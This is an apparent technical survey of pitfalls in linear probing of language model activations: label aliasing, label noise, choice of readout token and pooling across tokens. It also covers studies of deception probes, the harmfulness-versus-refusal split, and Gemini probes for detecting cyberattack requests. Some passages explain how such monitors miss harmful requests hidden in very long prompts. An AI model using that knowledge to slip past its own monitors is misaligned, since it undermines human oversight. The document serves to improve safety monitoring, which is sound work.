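Researchers often compare prompts, or stages of training, by fitting a new probe for each. If the scores differ, either the model's activations or the fitted probe may have changed. Aliasing makes a changed probe a real risk, because many different boundaries separate the ally trials perfectly but classify the rival trials differently.

Jayabahu tested this by giving the same Llama-3.1-8B model 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs for truth on rival trials that ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For two wordings that produced almost the same rate of deception, about 80 per cent, the AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.080. When Jayabahu froze the probe from one reference wording and applied it to the other 14, the AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On the wording with the largest gap, both probes classified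 every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Someone looking only at the refitted probes' scores would conclude that certain instructions make the model hide the truth.

Using a frozen probe can also make a feature look absent. When Jayabahu took a probe fitted on the game with a stated flag and applied it unchanged to the inferred bit in a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, its score fell to 0.282, although probes refitted on that task reached 1.000 by layer 24. Reporting both scores lets readers tell whether no direction works or only the old one fails.

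### Truth and negation

The labels used to train a truth probe can also fit a second feature, even when the model isn't deceiving anyone. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones, using only affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not", and concluded that it had learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training data.

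Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and added a negated version of each. They then modelled the activation at the last token of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τg + τpq,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is one that reverses with negation. In Llama 3 8B at layer 12, g separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 over both kinds of statement. The AUROC along q was close to one for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones.

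If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always +1 and the two vectors always occur together. The difference-in-means direction is then proportional to g + q. Among negated statements, true and false ones differ by 2(g − q), so the gap between their average scores along that direction is

2(g + q)·(g − q) = 2(|g|² − |q|²).

Bürger and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it follows from their equation. If g is the longer vector, the probe still works on negated statements, but less well. If q is longer, the ranking reverses. If they are equally long, the average scores are the same and the probe will appear to be at chance. Aliasing can therefore produce a null result as well as a reversed one, even though g separates true from false almost perfectly.

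With negated statements in the training data, the probe can separate g from q. The general direction then also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations. Topics can cause a similar problem. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A truth probe trained on a single topic may therefore rely partly on features of that topic.

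The same thing can happen with any two properties that usually occur together, such as a request being harmful and the model refusing to answer it.

### Labelling by fact or by belief

The label "true" can mean that a statement is correct or that the model represents it as correct. The two usually agree on subjects where the model is accurate, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could be detecting either.

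Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where an answer's correctness and the model's own judgement of it disagree. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. Some questions were mathematical and others asked for the names of film actors. Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, picked one of each, and then separately asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu used only the confident judgements, and took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model received the question about its belief.

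Lu first computed a difference-in-means direction from correctness labels alone in one subject and tested it in the other. The test used only correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. In all eight comparisons the direction tended to rank the wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for the model's judgement, equivalent to 0.126 to 0.433 for correctness. The direction therefore followed the model's judgement on these answers, even though the labels were based only on correctness. The algebra is the same as for negation. In Lu's model of the activations, which answers rank higher depends on whether judgement or correctness contributes the longer vector.

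A second analysis gave each property its own direction by averaging over the other. The direction for judgement predicted judgement in the other subject with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The direction for correctness scored only 0.167 to 0.441 for correctness, below chance every time. This looks like strong evidence that the models do not represent correctness separately, but it is weaker than it looks. Write c for the contribution of correctness to the activation and j for that of judgement. Within one subject, Lu's equations imply that correct but rejected answers outscore wrong but endorsed ones along c by an average of

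4(|c|² − c·j).

This is negative whenever j is long enough and points partly the same way as c. A probe that had learned from the conflicting cases could use the part of c that is perpendicular to j, if there is one. Lu did not test such probes, and says the results apply to average directions. The results also come from questions that a model gets right only some of the time, so they don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

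The right label depends on the probe's purpose. For flagging answers that are likely to be wrong, the label should be the fact. For detecting lies, it should be what the model believes, because a model that repeats a common misconception it believes isn't lying. Belief is harder to label. Lu's method of asking the model doesn't work if the model lies about that too, and even an honest "yes" may reflect commitment to an answer rather than an assessment of it. A simple alternative is to keep only statements that the model gets right in a neutral setting. Every label then matches both fact and belief, but the two can't be told apart in the data. A probe trained on these statements may work well on other things the model knows, but how it will behave where the model is mistaken is an open question.

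Researchers can look for aliasing before training anything by counting how often the candidate labels disagree. For example, many deception probes learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, as a substitute for telling honest answers from lies. If a model lies at rate d₁ under the honest instruction and d₂ under the deceptive one, with equally many trials of each, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree on a share

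½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of the trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8 per cent of trials under one honest instruction and 68.8 per cent under the matching deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5 per cent. Getting 25 cases of disagreement takes about 100 trials if the labels agree 75 per cent of the time, and 2,500 if they agree 99 per cent of the time. If the model always obeys, no number is enough.

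### Random errors in the labels

If two labels agree on 78.5 per cent of trials, using one in place of the other makes 21.5 per cent of the labels wrong. Careless annotators and automatic graders also produce some wrong labels, as does applying a whole response's label to every token in it.

Suppose that half the test examples are positive and that a random share e of the labels are flipped. Let A be the probe's AUROC with correct labels. To compute the measured AUROC, draw one example labelled positive and one labelled negative:

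- Both labels are right with probability (1 − e)², and the probe ranks the pair as labelled with probability A.
- Both are wrong with probability e², and the probability of the labelled order is 1 − A.
- Exactly one is wrong with probability 2e(1 − e). Both examples then really belong to the same class, so the probability is one half.

Adding these up gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5).

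With A = 0.95 and e = 0.3, the three terms are 0.4655, 0.0045 and 0.21, so an excellent probe looks mediocre, with a measured AUROC of 0.68. Even a perfect probe could score only 0.70. The formula is a special case of a result that Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*. In a theorem from *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the expected shift is likewise proportional to the distance from chance.

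Random label errors alone rarely hide a strong feature. They would have to make 44 per cent of the labels wrong to lower an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.55. Weak features are easier to hide. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.65 falls to 0.56, which is only about one standard deviation above chance with 50 positive and 50 negative test examples.

Wrong labels also lower a probe's measured AUROC more when the feature is rare. The general result of Charoenphakdee and colleagues replaces 1 − 2e with the share of real positives among examples labelled positive, minus their share among examples labelled negative. If one text in ten has the feature and one label in ten is wrong, half of the texts labelled positive are actually negative. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 then has a measured AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.86 when the classes are balanced.

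If someone relabels a sample carefully and so estimates e, the formula for balanced classes can be run backwards:

A = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5)/(1 − 2e).

This recovers 0.95 from 0.68, but only if the errors really are random.

When the classes are balanced, mislabelling a random fraction e of the training examples multiplies the expected difference between the class averages by 1 − 2e and leaves its direction unchanged. At e = 0.3 the difference shrinks to 40 per cent of its size while the sampling noise stays about the same, so estimating the direction equally well takes roughly six times as many examples. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the best classifier for AUROC stays the same under such errors if the loss function is symmetric, meaning that the losses for a score and for its negative add up to a constant. The logistic loss is not symmetric, so for logistic regression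 the wrong labels can also change the direction it finds.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Systematic errors do more harm than random ones because a probe can learn them. If an automatic grader marks correct answers as wrong when they are long, length helps predict its labels, so training moves the probe towards detecting length. Held-out examples labelled by the same grader don't reveal this, because a probe that has learned the grader's mistakes scores better on them than one that reads the intended feature.

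The effect of wrong labels on a probe's score also depends on which examples are mislabeled. Suppose a perfect probe is tested on 100 positive and 100 negative texts, with 30 wrong labels in each class. If the errors are random, the expected AUROC is about 0.70. If they fall on the clearest cases, which are the highest-scoring positives and the lowest-scoring negatives, the AUROC is 0.49 and the feature looks absent. If they fall on the borderline cases, it is 0.91. The error rate is the same in all three test sets, so it isn't enough on its own to judge how far to trust a null result.

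Wrong training labels can reduce a classifier's accuracy more when the errors are concentrated on one similar topic than when they are random. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested both kinds of error on a linear classifier that used word frequencies to sort texts into 12 topics. Changing 20 per cent of the training labels to random other topics lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. Changing the same share to the topic most easily confused with the correct one, such as from login questions to password questions, lowered it by 10.1 points. At 40 per cent, the losses were 19.5 and 35.1 points. A likely reason is that random errors leave the correct topic far more common than any single wrong one, whereas concentrated errors at 40 per cent make one wrong topic almost as common as the correct one.

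Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied how partly wrong labels affect the evaluation of methods for predicting whether a model's answer is correct, including linear probes. The labels often come from programs that compare an answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a popular measure of shared words, favours short answers in its usual form. Several of the methods do too. For example, one multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so every extra token lowers its score. The labels and scores therefore err in the same direction, which makes the method look better than it is. Counting the length of the answer was competitive with real methods under word-overlap labels, but came last under labels from a language model acting as judge, which agreed better with human annotators. The relative performance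 of the probes also changed greatly with the choice of labels.

Label errors that are unrelated to a method's scores pull every method's measured AUROC towards 0.5, as the formula above shows. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC noisy but unbiased in this case, which is true only in the sense that the errors favour no particular method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives a bias from random errors as well as systematic ones.

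The probes in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) learned from stored labels that mark some correct answers as incorrect. Problems whose reference answer is "yes", "no" or a letter account for 47 per cent of the solutions labelled incorrect for the study's 4-billion-parameter model. If the grader's mistakes are concentrated in those problems, a probe could score well by recognising the type of question, and a probe that tracked real errors would score worse because it would disagree with the wrong labels. Checking a random sample of labels by hand would give the error rate, but finding a pattern in the errors would also require comparing that rate across answer formats, lengths and topics.

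## Choosing which token to read

After settling the labels, the researcher chooses a readout position, the token whose activation the probe reads. The usual choice is the last token, because only its activation can draw on the whole text. But a feature can be fairly easy to read at one token while probe accuracy is at chance one token later, so a probe at the last token can miss a feature that is readable nearby.

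### Why information sits at some tokens and not at others

Because a left-to-right model's activations can't depend on later tokens, a probe that reads too early can't find the feature. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses one true and one false statement about each of many cities, such as "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". The two statements are identical through "in", so their activations on those words are also identical at every layer, and a probe that reads any of those words gives both statements the same score. Across the whole dataset, the true and false statements therefore get the same set of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5 regardless of the probe or the amount of data.

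The tokens from the country name onwards can encode whether the statement is true, but not necessarily in a form that a probe can read. During training, an activation matters only through its effect on the prediction of the next token and on predictions at later tokens that attend to it. If a feature helps with neither, training doesn't push the model to keep it readable at that token, and any remaining difference between prompts may be too small for a probe to use.

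Marks and Tegmark looked for the tokens that matter using activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model a prompt with two example statements marked TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", making the statement true. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run one at a time and measured how far each copy moved the output from FALSE towards TRUE.

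Activations had a large effect in three places: at the city's name, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and at the end of the prompt. Those at the city's name probably represent the city, and those at the end of the prompt represent the verdict the model is about to give. The last word, "Canada", and the full stop are the same in both prompts, so any difference between the activations there must come from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations at these two tokens store whether the statement is true.

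They therefore trained their probes on activations at the full stop. When they plotted activations at the last word instead, statements sometimes clustered by that word, so those ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. A probe can learn to ignore such differences, but this is harder with few training examples. The full stop isn't always the right token either. The largest LLaMA-2 model (70 billion parameters) gathered information there for statements about cities but not for statements about what Spanish words mean.

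Sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative) behaves similarly. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is". Some attention heads copy the sentiment of "horrible" and "hated" to the second "movie", so the activation at this neutral word carries the reviewer's opinion. Other heads read the sentiment from there and from the two words themselves when the model predicts the next word.

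Tigges and colleagues found that models also gather sentiment at commas, full stops and names. They tested how much this matters by deleting the sentiment direction while a model classified real film reviews. Deleting it everywhere removed 76 per cent of the model's above-chance accuracy, and deleting it only at commas removed 36 per cent. A plausible reason is that later tokens can then get the gist of a clause from one place instead of from every word.

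### Reading the answer itself

The choice of token can matter a great deal when the decisive words are in the middle of a long text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and continue for several more words. Earlier studies had usually read the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues also read "Hartford", which they call the exact answer. They define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct.

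The study tested the base and instruction-tuned ("Instruct") versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film roles, sentiment, logical inference and pronouns. The models wrote free-form answers, always choosing the most probable next token, and the researchers labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. For each token position, they trained linear probes and used validation data to pick the best layer. The probes read the output of a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. In preliminary tests, reading the residual stream instead made no significant difference.

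The table gives AUROC for a selection of models and datasets, with the positions in the order in which they occur.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of exact answer | Second-last token of response | Last token of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Math (arithmetic) | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
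| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA (questions with source texts) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, Winobias (pronouns) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B, Winogrande (pronouns) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B, Movies (film roles) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B, NLI (logical inference) | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too large", shows how the choice of token can make a feature look absent. Probes on Mistral-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.51, about chance, at both the end of the question and the end of the response. A researcher who read only those tokens could easily have concluded that the model has no information about whether its answers to such questions are right. But the AUROC was 0.69 at the last token of the exact answer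 and 0.66 at the second-last token of the response, so reading one token before the end of the response would have been enough to change her conclusion.

The effect is smaller in most of the other cases. Averaged over the ten datasets, moving from the last token of the response to the last token of the exact answer raised the AUROC by about 0.09 for Mistral-7B and 0.10 for both Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B. But on the film-role questions, Mistral-7B's scores were almost the same at every position, and on logical inference the best position was the end of the question.

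When the answer had several tokens, the last one worked better than the first, as one would expect from a left-to-right model. If the tokenizer splits "Hartford" into "Hart" and "ford", the activation at "Hart" cannot depend on "ford". The token just after the answer worked about as well as the answer's last token.

A probe can predict whether an answer will be correct from the activation at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this activation reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. If so, the probe detects which questions are hard for the model rather than mistakes in particular answers. When a model answers the same question several times with some randomness, the probe reads the same activation each time and gives every answer the same score. Its AUROC for telling the right answers to that question from the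 wrong ones is therefore exactly 0.5.

A probe at the exact answer can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used this probe to choose one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, mainly those where the model was usually wrong or had no consistent answer.

Part of the improvement might come from how the researchers found the exact answer. For open-ended questions, they first searched each response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they used Mistral-7B-Instruct to extract the answer the response gave. Correct and incorrect answers therefore often went through different procedures, and if these cut answers off at slightly different places, a probe could use that as a clue to correctness. This can't explain the whole improvement, because the AUROC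 also rose on the logical inference task, from 0.85 at the end of the response to 0.93 at the exact answer for Mistral-7B-Instruct. That task has only three possible answers, and for tasks with a fixed set of answers the researchers used simple rules on every response.

### Harmfulness and refusal a few tokens apart

The choice of token can matter even when both candidates can attend to all the relevant text. Chat models receive each user message in a fixed format, which ends with a few tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the format, both of which can attend to the whole instruction. Earlier work on how models refuse harmful requests had mostly read the last token of the format.

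Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" mostly match on ordinary examples. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?", probably because of the word "sever".

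For each layer and position, they first averaged the activations of harmful instructions that the model refused and those of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then gave each of the mistakes a clustering score,

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀),

where h is the activation, μ₁ is the average for refused harmful instructions and μ₀ is the average for accepted harmless ones. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A positive score therefore means that the activation is more like those of refused harmful instructions. For example, cosines of 0.7 with μ₁ and 0.5 with μ₀ give a score of 0.2.

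If the activations are grouped by harmfulness, an accepted harmful instruction should have a positive score. If they are grouped by refusal, its score should be negative. The average scores in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B (all chat versions) followed this pattern:

| | Last token of the instruction | Last token of the chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | positive | negative |
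| Harmless but refused | negative | positive |

The activations group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the format. The grouping at the end of the format appears in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2.

At the end of the instruction, the average scores correctly mark the accepted harmful instructions as harmful and the refused question about leaving a job as harmless. The model therefore seems to have represented harmfulness correctly and then made the wrong decision about whether to refuse. At the last token, the scores are reversed, so someone who read only that token would have wrongly concluded that the model represented harmfulness incorrectly.

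Harmfulness may still be readable at the last token. The clustering score measures which group an activation resembles more, so a strong refusal signal can hide a weaker harmfulness signal. A probe trained on both harmful and harmless instructions, with accepted and refused examples of each, might still find it. Zhao and colleagues also selected the accepted and refused harmful instructions separately for each position, and drew the accepted ones partly from a different dataset, so some of the contrast may reflect the choice of prompts. In a further test on Llama 2, which scored the same instructions at both positions, the refused harmless instructions had clearly negative harmfulness scores, and many of the accepted harmful ones had positive scores.

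The two positions also yield different directions for steering. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction, as the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions, and a refusal direction at the end of the format, as the difference in means between refused and accepted ones. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. Counting refusals therefore doesn't show whether the two directions represent different things.

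The researchers used what they call a reply-inversion test to distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. After each instruction they added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally refuses instructions it represents as harmful, but in this test it should answer "Certainly". For harmless instructions, it normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

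The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The same direction produced refusals in one task and "Certainly" in the other, so it can't simply be promoting certain words. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. If adding it promotes words like "No", a harmless instruction will still get "No" even if the model's judgement has changed. The researchers also had to add the two directions at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole prompt, including the chat format.

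They repeated the clustering analysis at the two tokens before the instruction's last token and at every chat-format token after the instruction. When they averaged the scores over the middle layers, only the instruction's last token gave the scores expected for harmfulness on both kinds of mistake in all three models. Reading one token earlier or later could therefore have hidden the result.

Reading only the last token could also have hidden differences between kinds of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for one category (hate, harassment and violence) had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. Activations at the end of the format look much the same for different kinds of harmful request, perhaps because the model responds to them in much the same way.

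### When neighbouring positions agree

Several positions can also work equally well. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, such as solving an equation or writing a story. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that task. They then trained linear probes to predict a task's utility from a prompt that contained only that task.

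Gilg and colleagues compared three tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the assistant's: the token that closes the user's turn, the token that names the assistant, and the last token before the model starts to write. On Gemma, the correlation between predicted and actual utility differed by at most about 0.01 among the three. In one comparison across layers, it peaked at 0.835 for the token that names the assistant and 0.825 for the one that closes the user's turn. On Qwen, the two later tokens did slightly better than the first. Averaging the activations over the words of the task did visibly worse on Gemma, and they didn't try it on Qwen.

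According to Gilg and colleagues, probes trained at any of these positions in the middle and later layers point in essentially the same direction. The cosine similarities they report compare different layers at the same position, which is only indirect evidence that directions match across positions. Two probes can be equally accurate and still point in different directions.

These results are compatible with those on harmfulness and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found a contrast between the last token of the instruction and the chat format that follows it, but all three boundary tokens here belong to the chat format. A fair comparison between the two studies would need a preference probe at the last word of the task. Without one, the Gemma result shows that the choice among these formatting tokens makes little difference for this feature, but it provides little evidence about tokens elsewhere.

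Patching suggests why the boundary is a good place to look for preferences in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues showed the model the same two tasks in both orders, then copied activations from one run into the other at the token that closes the user's turn and the line break after it. Copying them at all layers at once reversed the model's choice in 56.9 per cent of 9,611 cases, so these tokens evidently store information about the choice before the model starts to write.

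Some of that information concerns the order of the tasks. In a smaller set of cases, copying reversed the choice about 84 per cent of the time when both prompts contained the same tasks, and about 31 per cent of the time when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. With unrelated tasks, the copied activation can't specify which task to choose, but it can still favour whichever comes first or second. A probe that predicts the choice from this token could therefore be detecting the chosen task's position in the prompt. Showing each pair in both orders separates the effect of position from a preference for the task itself.

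### How to choose a position

The researcher can start by asking where the text first determines the feature, and where the model would need it later. This usually gives a short list:

- the last token of the words that the label describes, such as the exact answer, and the token after it
- the punctuation mark that ends the clause or sentence
- the last token of the user's instruction
- each token of the chat format between the instruction and the model's reply
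- one token from before the text determines the feature, as a baseline

The baseline shows how much of the score comes from something other than the feature. In the paired statements about cities, it has to be 0.5. In the study by Orgad and colleagues, the end of the question serves as a similar baseline. Its score of 0.72 on arithmetic suggests how well one can predict Mistral-7B-Instruct's mistakes from the questions alone. If the baseline score is as high as the scores at the other positions, the probe may not be reading the intended feature at any of them.

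The next step is to train the same probe at every candidate position and every layer, and plot the scores as a grid. Eight positions in a 32-layer model give 256 probes, which is manageable because each one is small. The best layer may differ between positions, so comparing all the positions at one layer can make a good position look bad. The researcher should run only the chosen probe on the test set. If several positions each carry part of the signal, averaging over them or using an attention probe may work better than reading any single token.

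The grid is useful only if each column really contains the intended token, and mistakes here are easy to make. Software often lets researchers ask for the last token as position −1, but what they get depends on the tokenizer and the settings:

- If the software has filled up shorter texts with blank tokens at the end so that all the texts have the same length, position −1 may be a blank.
- If the prompt leaves out the opening of the assistant's turn, the last token belongs to the end of the user's turn.
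- If the tokenizer joins punctuation marks, the full stop may not have a token of its own. A statement about the meaning of a Spanish word ends with a quotation mark and a full stop, which may be a single token.
- If an answer takes two tokens in one model and three in another, counting forward from its first token leads to different places.

Chat formats also differ in which tokens they contain. Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma and Qwen use different tokens at the boundary between turns, but the tokens match one for one, so a researcher can compare the same positions in both models. Llama 2's format closes the instruction with a tag and has no token that names the assistant, so a researcher can't compare that position in Llama 2.

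Researchers can find the token more safely by searching for the relevant text and converting its character position into a token index. They can check the result by printing the selected token for every example and counting the distinct strings. A position in the chat format should give the same string every time, and an exact-answer position should give the end of each answer. If blanks, line breaks or stray quotation marks appear instead of answers, the index is wrong, and a null result at that position is not evidence that the model lacks the feature.

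## Combining many tokens into one reading

Reading a single token works when the researcher knows where the feature will be readable, but often she doesn't. A lie can come anywhere in a long reply, and a model that reasons step by step may reach its answer early in one response and late in the next. The usual solution is pooling, which combines the activations or probe scores of many tokens into one score for the whole text. Different pooling methods suit different distributions of the signal across tokens, so the wrong method can make a feature look absent, just as the wrong token can.

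### Pooling rules

Let h₁ to hₙ be the activations of a text's n tokens at one layer. The most common rules are these:

| Rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Average the activations | w·[(h₁ + … + hₙ)/n] + b |
| Average the scores | [(w·h₁ + b) + … + (w·hₙ + b)]/n |
| Take the maximum | the largest of w·h₁ + b, …, w·hₙ + b |
| Attention probe | a₁(v·h₁) + … + aₙ(v·hₙ) + b, where aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / [exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ)] |

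For a linear probe, the first two rows give the same number. They differ if the probe has a hidden layer or if each score passes through the sigmoid before averaging. Scoring each token before averaging also lets the researcher inspect the individual scores, which *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses to draw heatmaps of where a probe responds.

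When tokens are combined by taking the maximum, it matters whether this happens before or after the probe is applied, even if the probe is linear. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) takes the largest value of each entry across the tokens and gives the resulting vector to the probe. That vector may not match the activation of any token in the text, and it loses any feature that shows up as an unusually low value. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, tested the maximum for detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), using three models and four question-answering datasets. Taking the maximum of the raw activations did worse than averaging them in 9 of the 12 combinations. When a trained layer first turned each activation into a set of features, the maximum did best in all 12.

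An attention probe learns a vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a vector v, which determines what the probe reads from each token. If q is zero, every token gets the same weight and the probe takes an average. If q is very long, nearly all the weight usually goes to one token. The version from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adds a learned preference for early or late tokens. If the preference for late tokens is strong enough, the probe reads only the last one. An attention probe can therefore reproduce simpler rules, but it has to learn which one to use from the data.

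### How averaging hides a local signal

Suppose that the score at every token contains independent noise with standard deviation s, and that in positive texts k of the n tokens score higher by d. Averaging reduces the shift to kd/n and the noise to s/√n. The separation between positive and negative texts, measured in standard deviations, is then

(kd/n) ÷ (s/√n) = kd/(s√n).

If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. Suppose one token in 100 is informative, with a shift of three standard deviations. A probe that reads only that token has an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. Averaging over all 100 tokens reduces the separation to 3/√100 = 0.3 and the AUROC to 0.58. With 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, an AUROC of 0.58 is only about one and a half standard deviations above chance.

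Averaging helps when the signal is weak but everywhere. If all 100 tokens carry a shift of 0.3 standard deviations, any single token gives an AUROC of 0.58 and the average gives 0.98. The break-even point is k = √n, which is 10 tokens in 100. The maximum falls between the two in both cases:

| | One token in 100 shifted by 3 | All 100 tokens shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single token | 0.98 | 0.58 |
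| Average | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Noise in real activations is unlikely to be independent, because the tokens of one text share a topic and a style. If the noise at any two tokens has correlation ρ, the separation becomes

kd / (s√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ])).

If the noise on different tokens has a correlation of 0.1, the AUROC of the averaged reading falls from 0.58 to 0.53 when one token carries the signal, and from 0.98 to 0.74 when all of them do. Adding more tokens then barely helps, because the shared part of the noise does not average out. A probe trained on averages can partly avoid this by finding a direction with less shared noise, if it has enough examples. The model may also copy the feature to later tokens, which helps by making k, the number of tokens that carry the signal, larger than the number of words that express the feature.

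Google DeepMind found severe dilution when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of code. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The linear probe that averaged across tokens missed 13.69 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99.13 per cent of those in long ones.

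An attention probe trained on the same short prompts did little better, missing 87.88 per cent of the long attacks. This may be because the formula for the weights gives a relevant token less weight in a longer text. If q·h is 8 at the one relevant token and 0 at all the others, the relevant token gets about 97 per cent of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.3 per cent in a text of a million. When Kramár and colleagues included long prompts in the training data, an attention probe missed only 1.34 per cent, but training cost 22 times as much.

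Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because a long text can trigger an alarm by chance. The highest of 100 random scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is 4.9 above. One of the probes was trained with attention weights but used the maximum at test time. It caught every long attack but also flagged 43.97 per cent of harmless long prompts. A probe that averaged scores within windows of ten tokens and then took the highest average was a good compromise. It missed 3.03 per cent of long attacks and flagged 1.23 per cent of harmless long prompts, even though it had been trained only on short prompts.

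These error rates depend on alarm thresholds the researchers set using other, mostly shorter prompts. A long attack can fall below the threshold and still score higher than harmless prompts of the same length, so a miss rate of 99 per cent doesn't imply an AUROC near 0.5. Length can also inflate a probe's AUROC. If positive responses are usually longer than negative ones, taking the maximum over tokens will tend to rank them higher even if the probe's direction is random.

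Dilution also affects training. Training adjusts a probe's weights according to the gradient, which measures how the probe's output changes as those weights change. Fujikawa and Sato compare the gradients for a positive response in which only k of n tokens are informative and the rest contribute nothing. They prove that the squared length of the gradient is larger with the maximum than with averaging, by a factor that grows at least as fast as (n/k)². They add that this doesn't prove that the maximum trains faster overall.

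### When the signal is spread out

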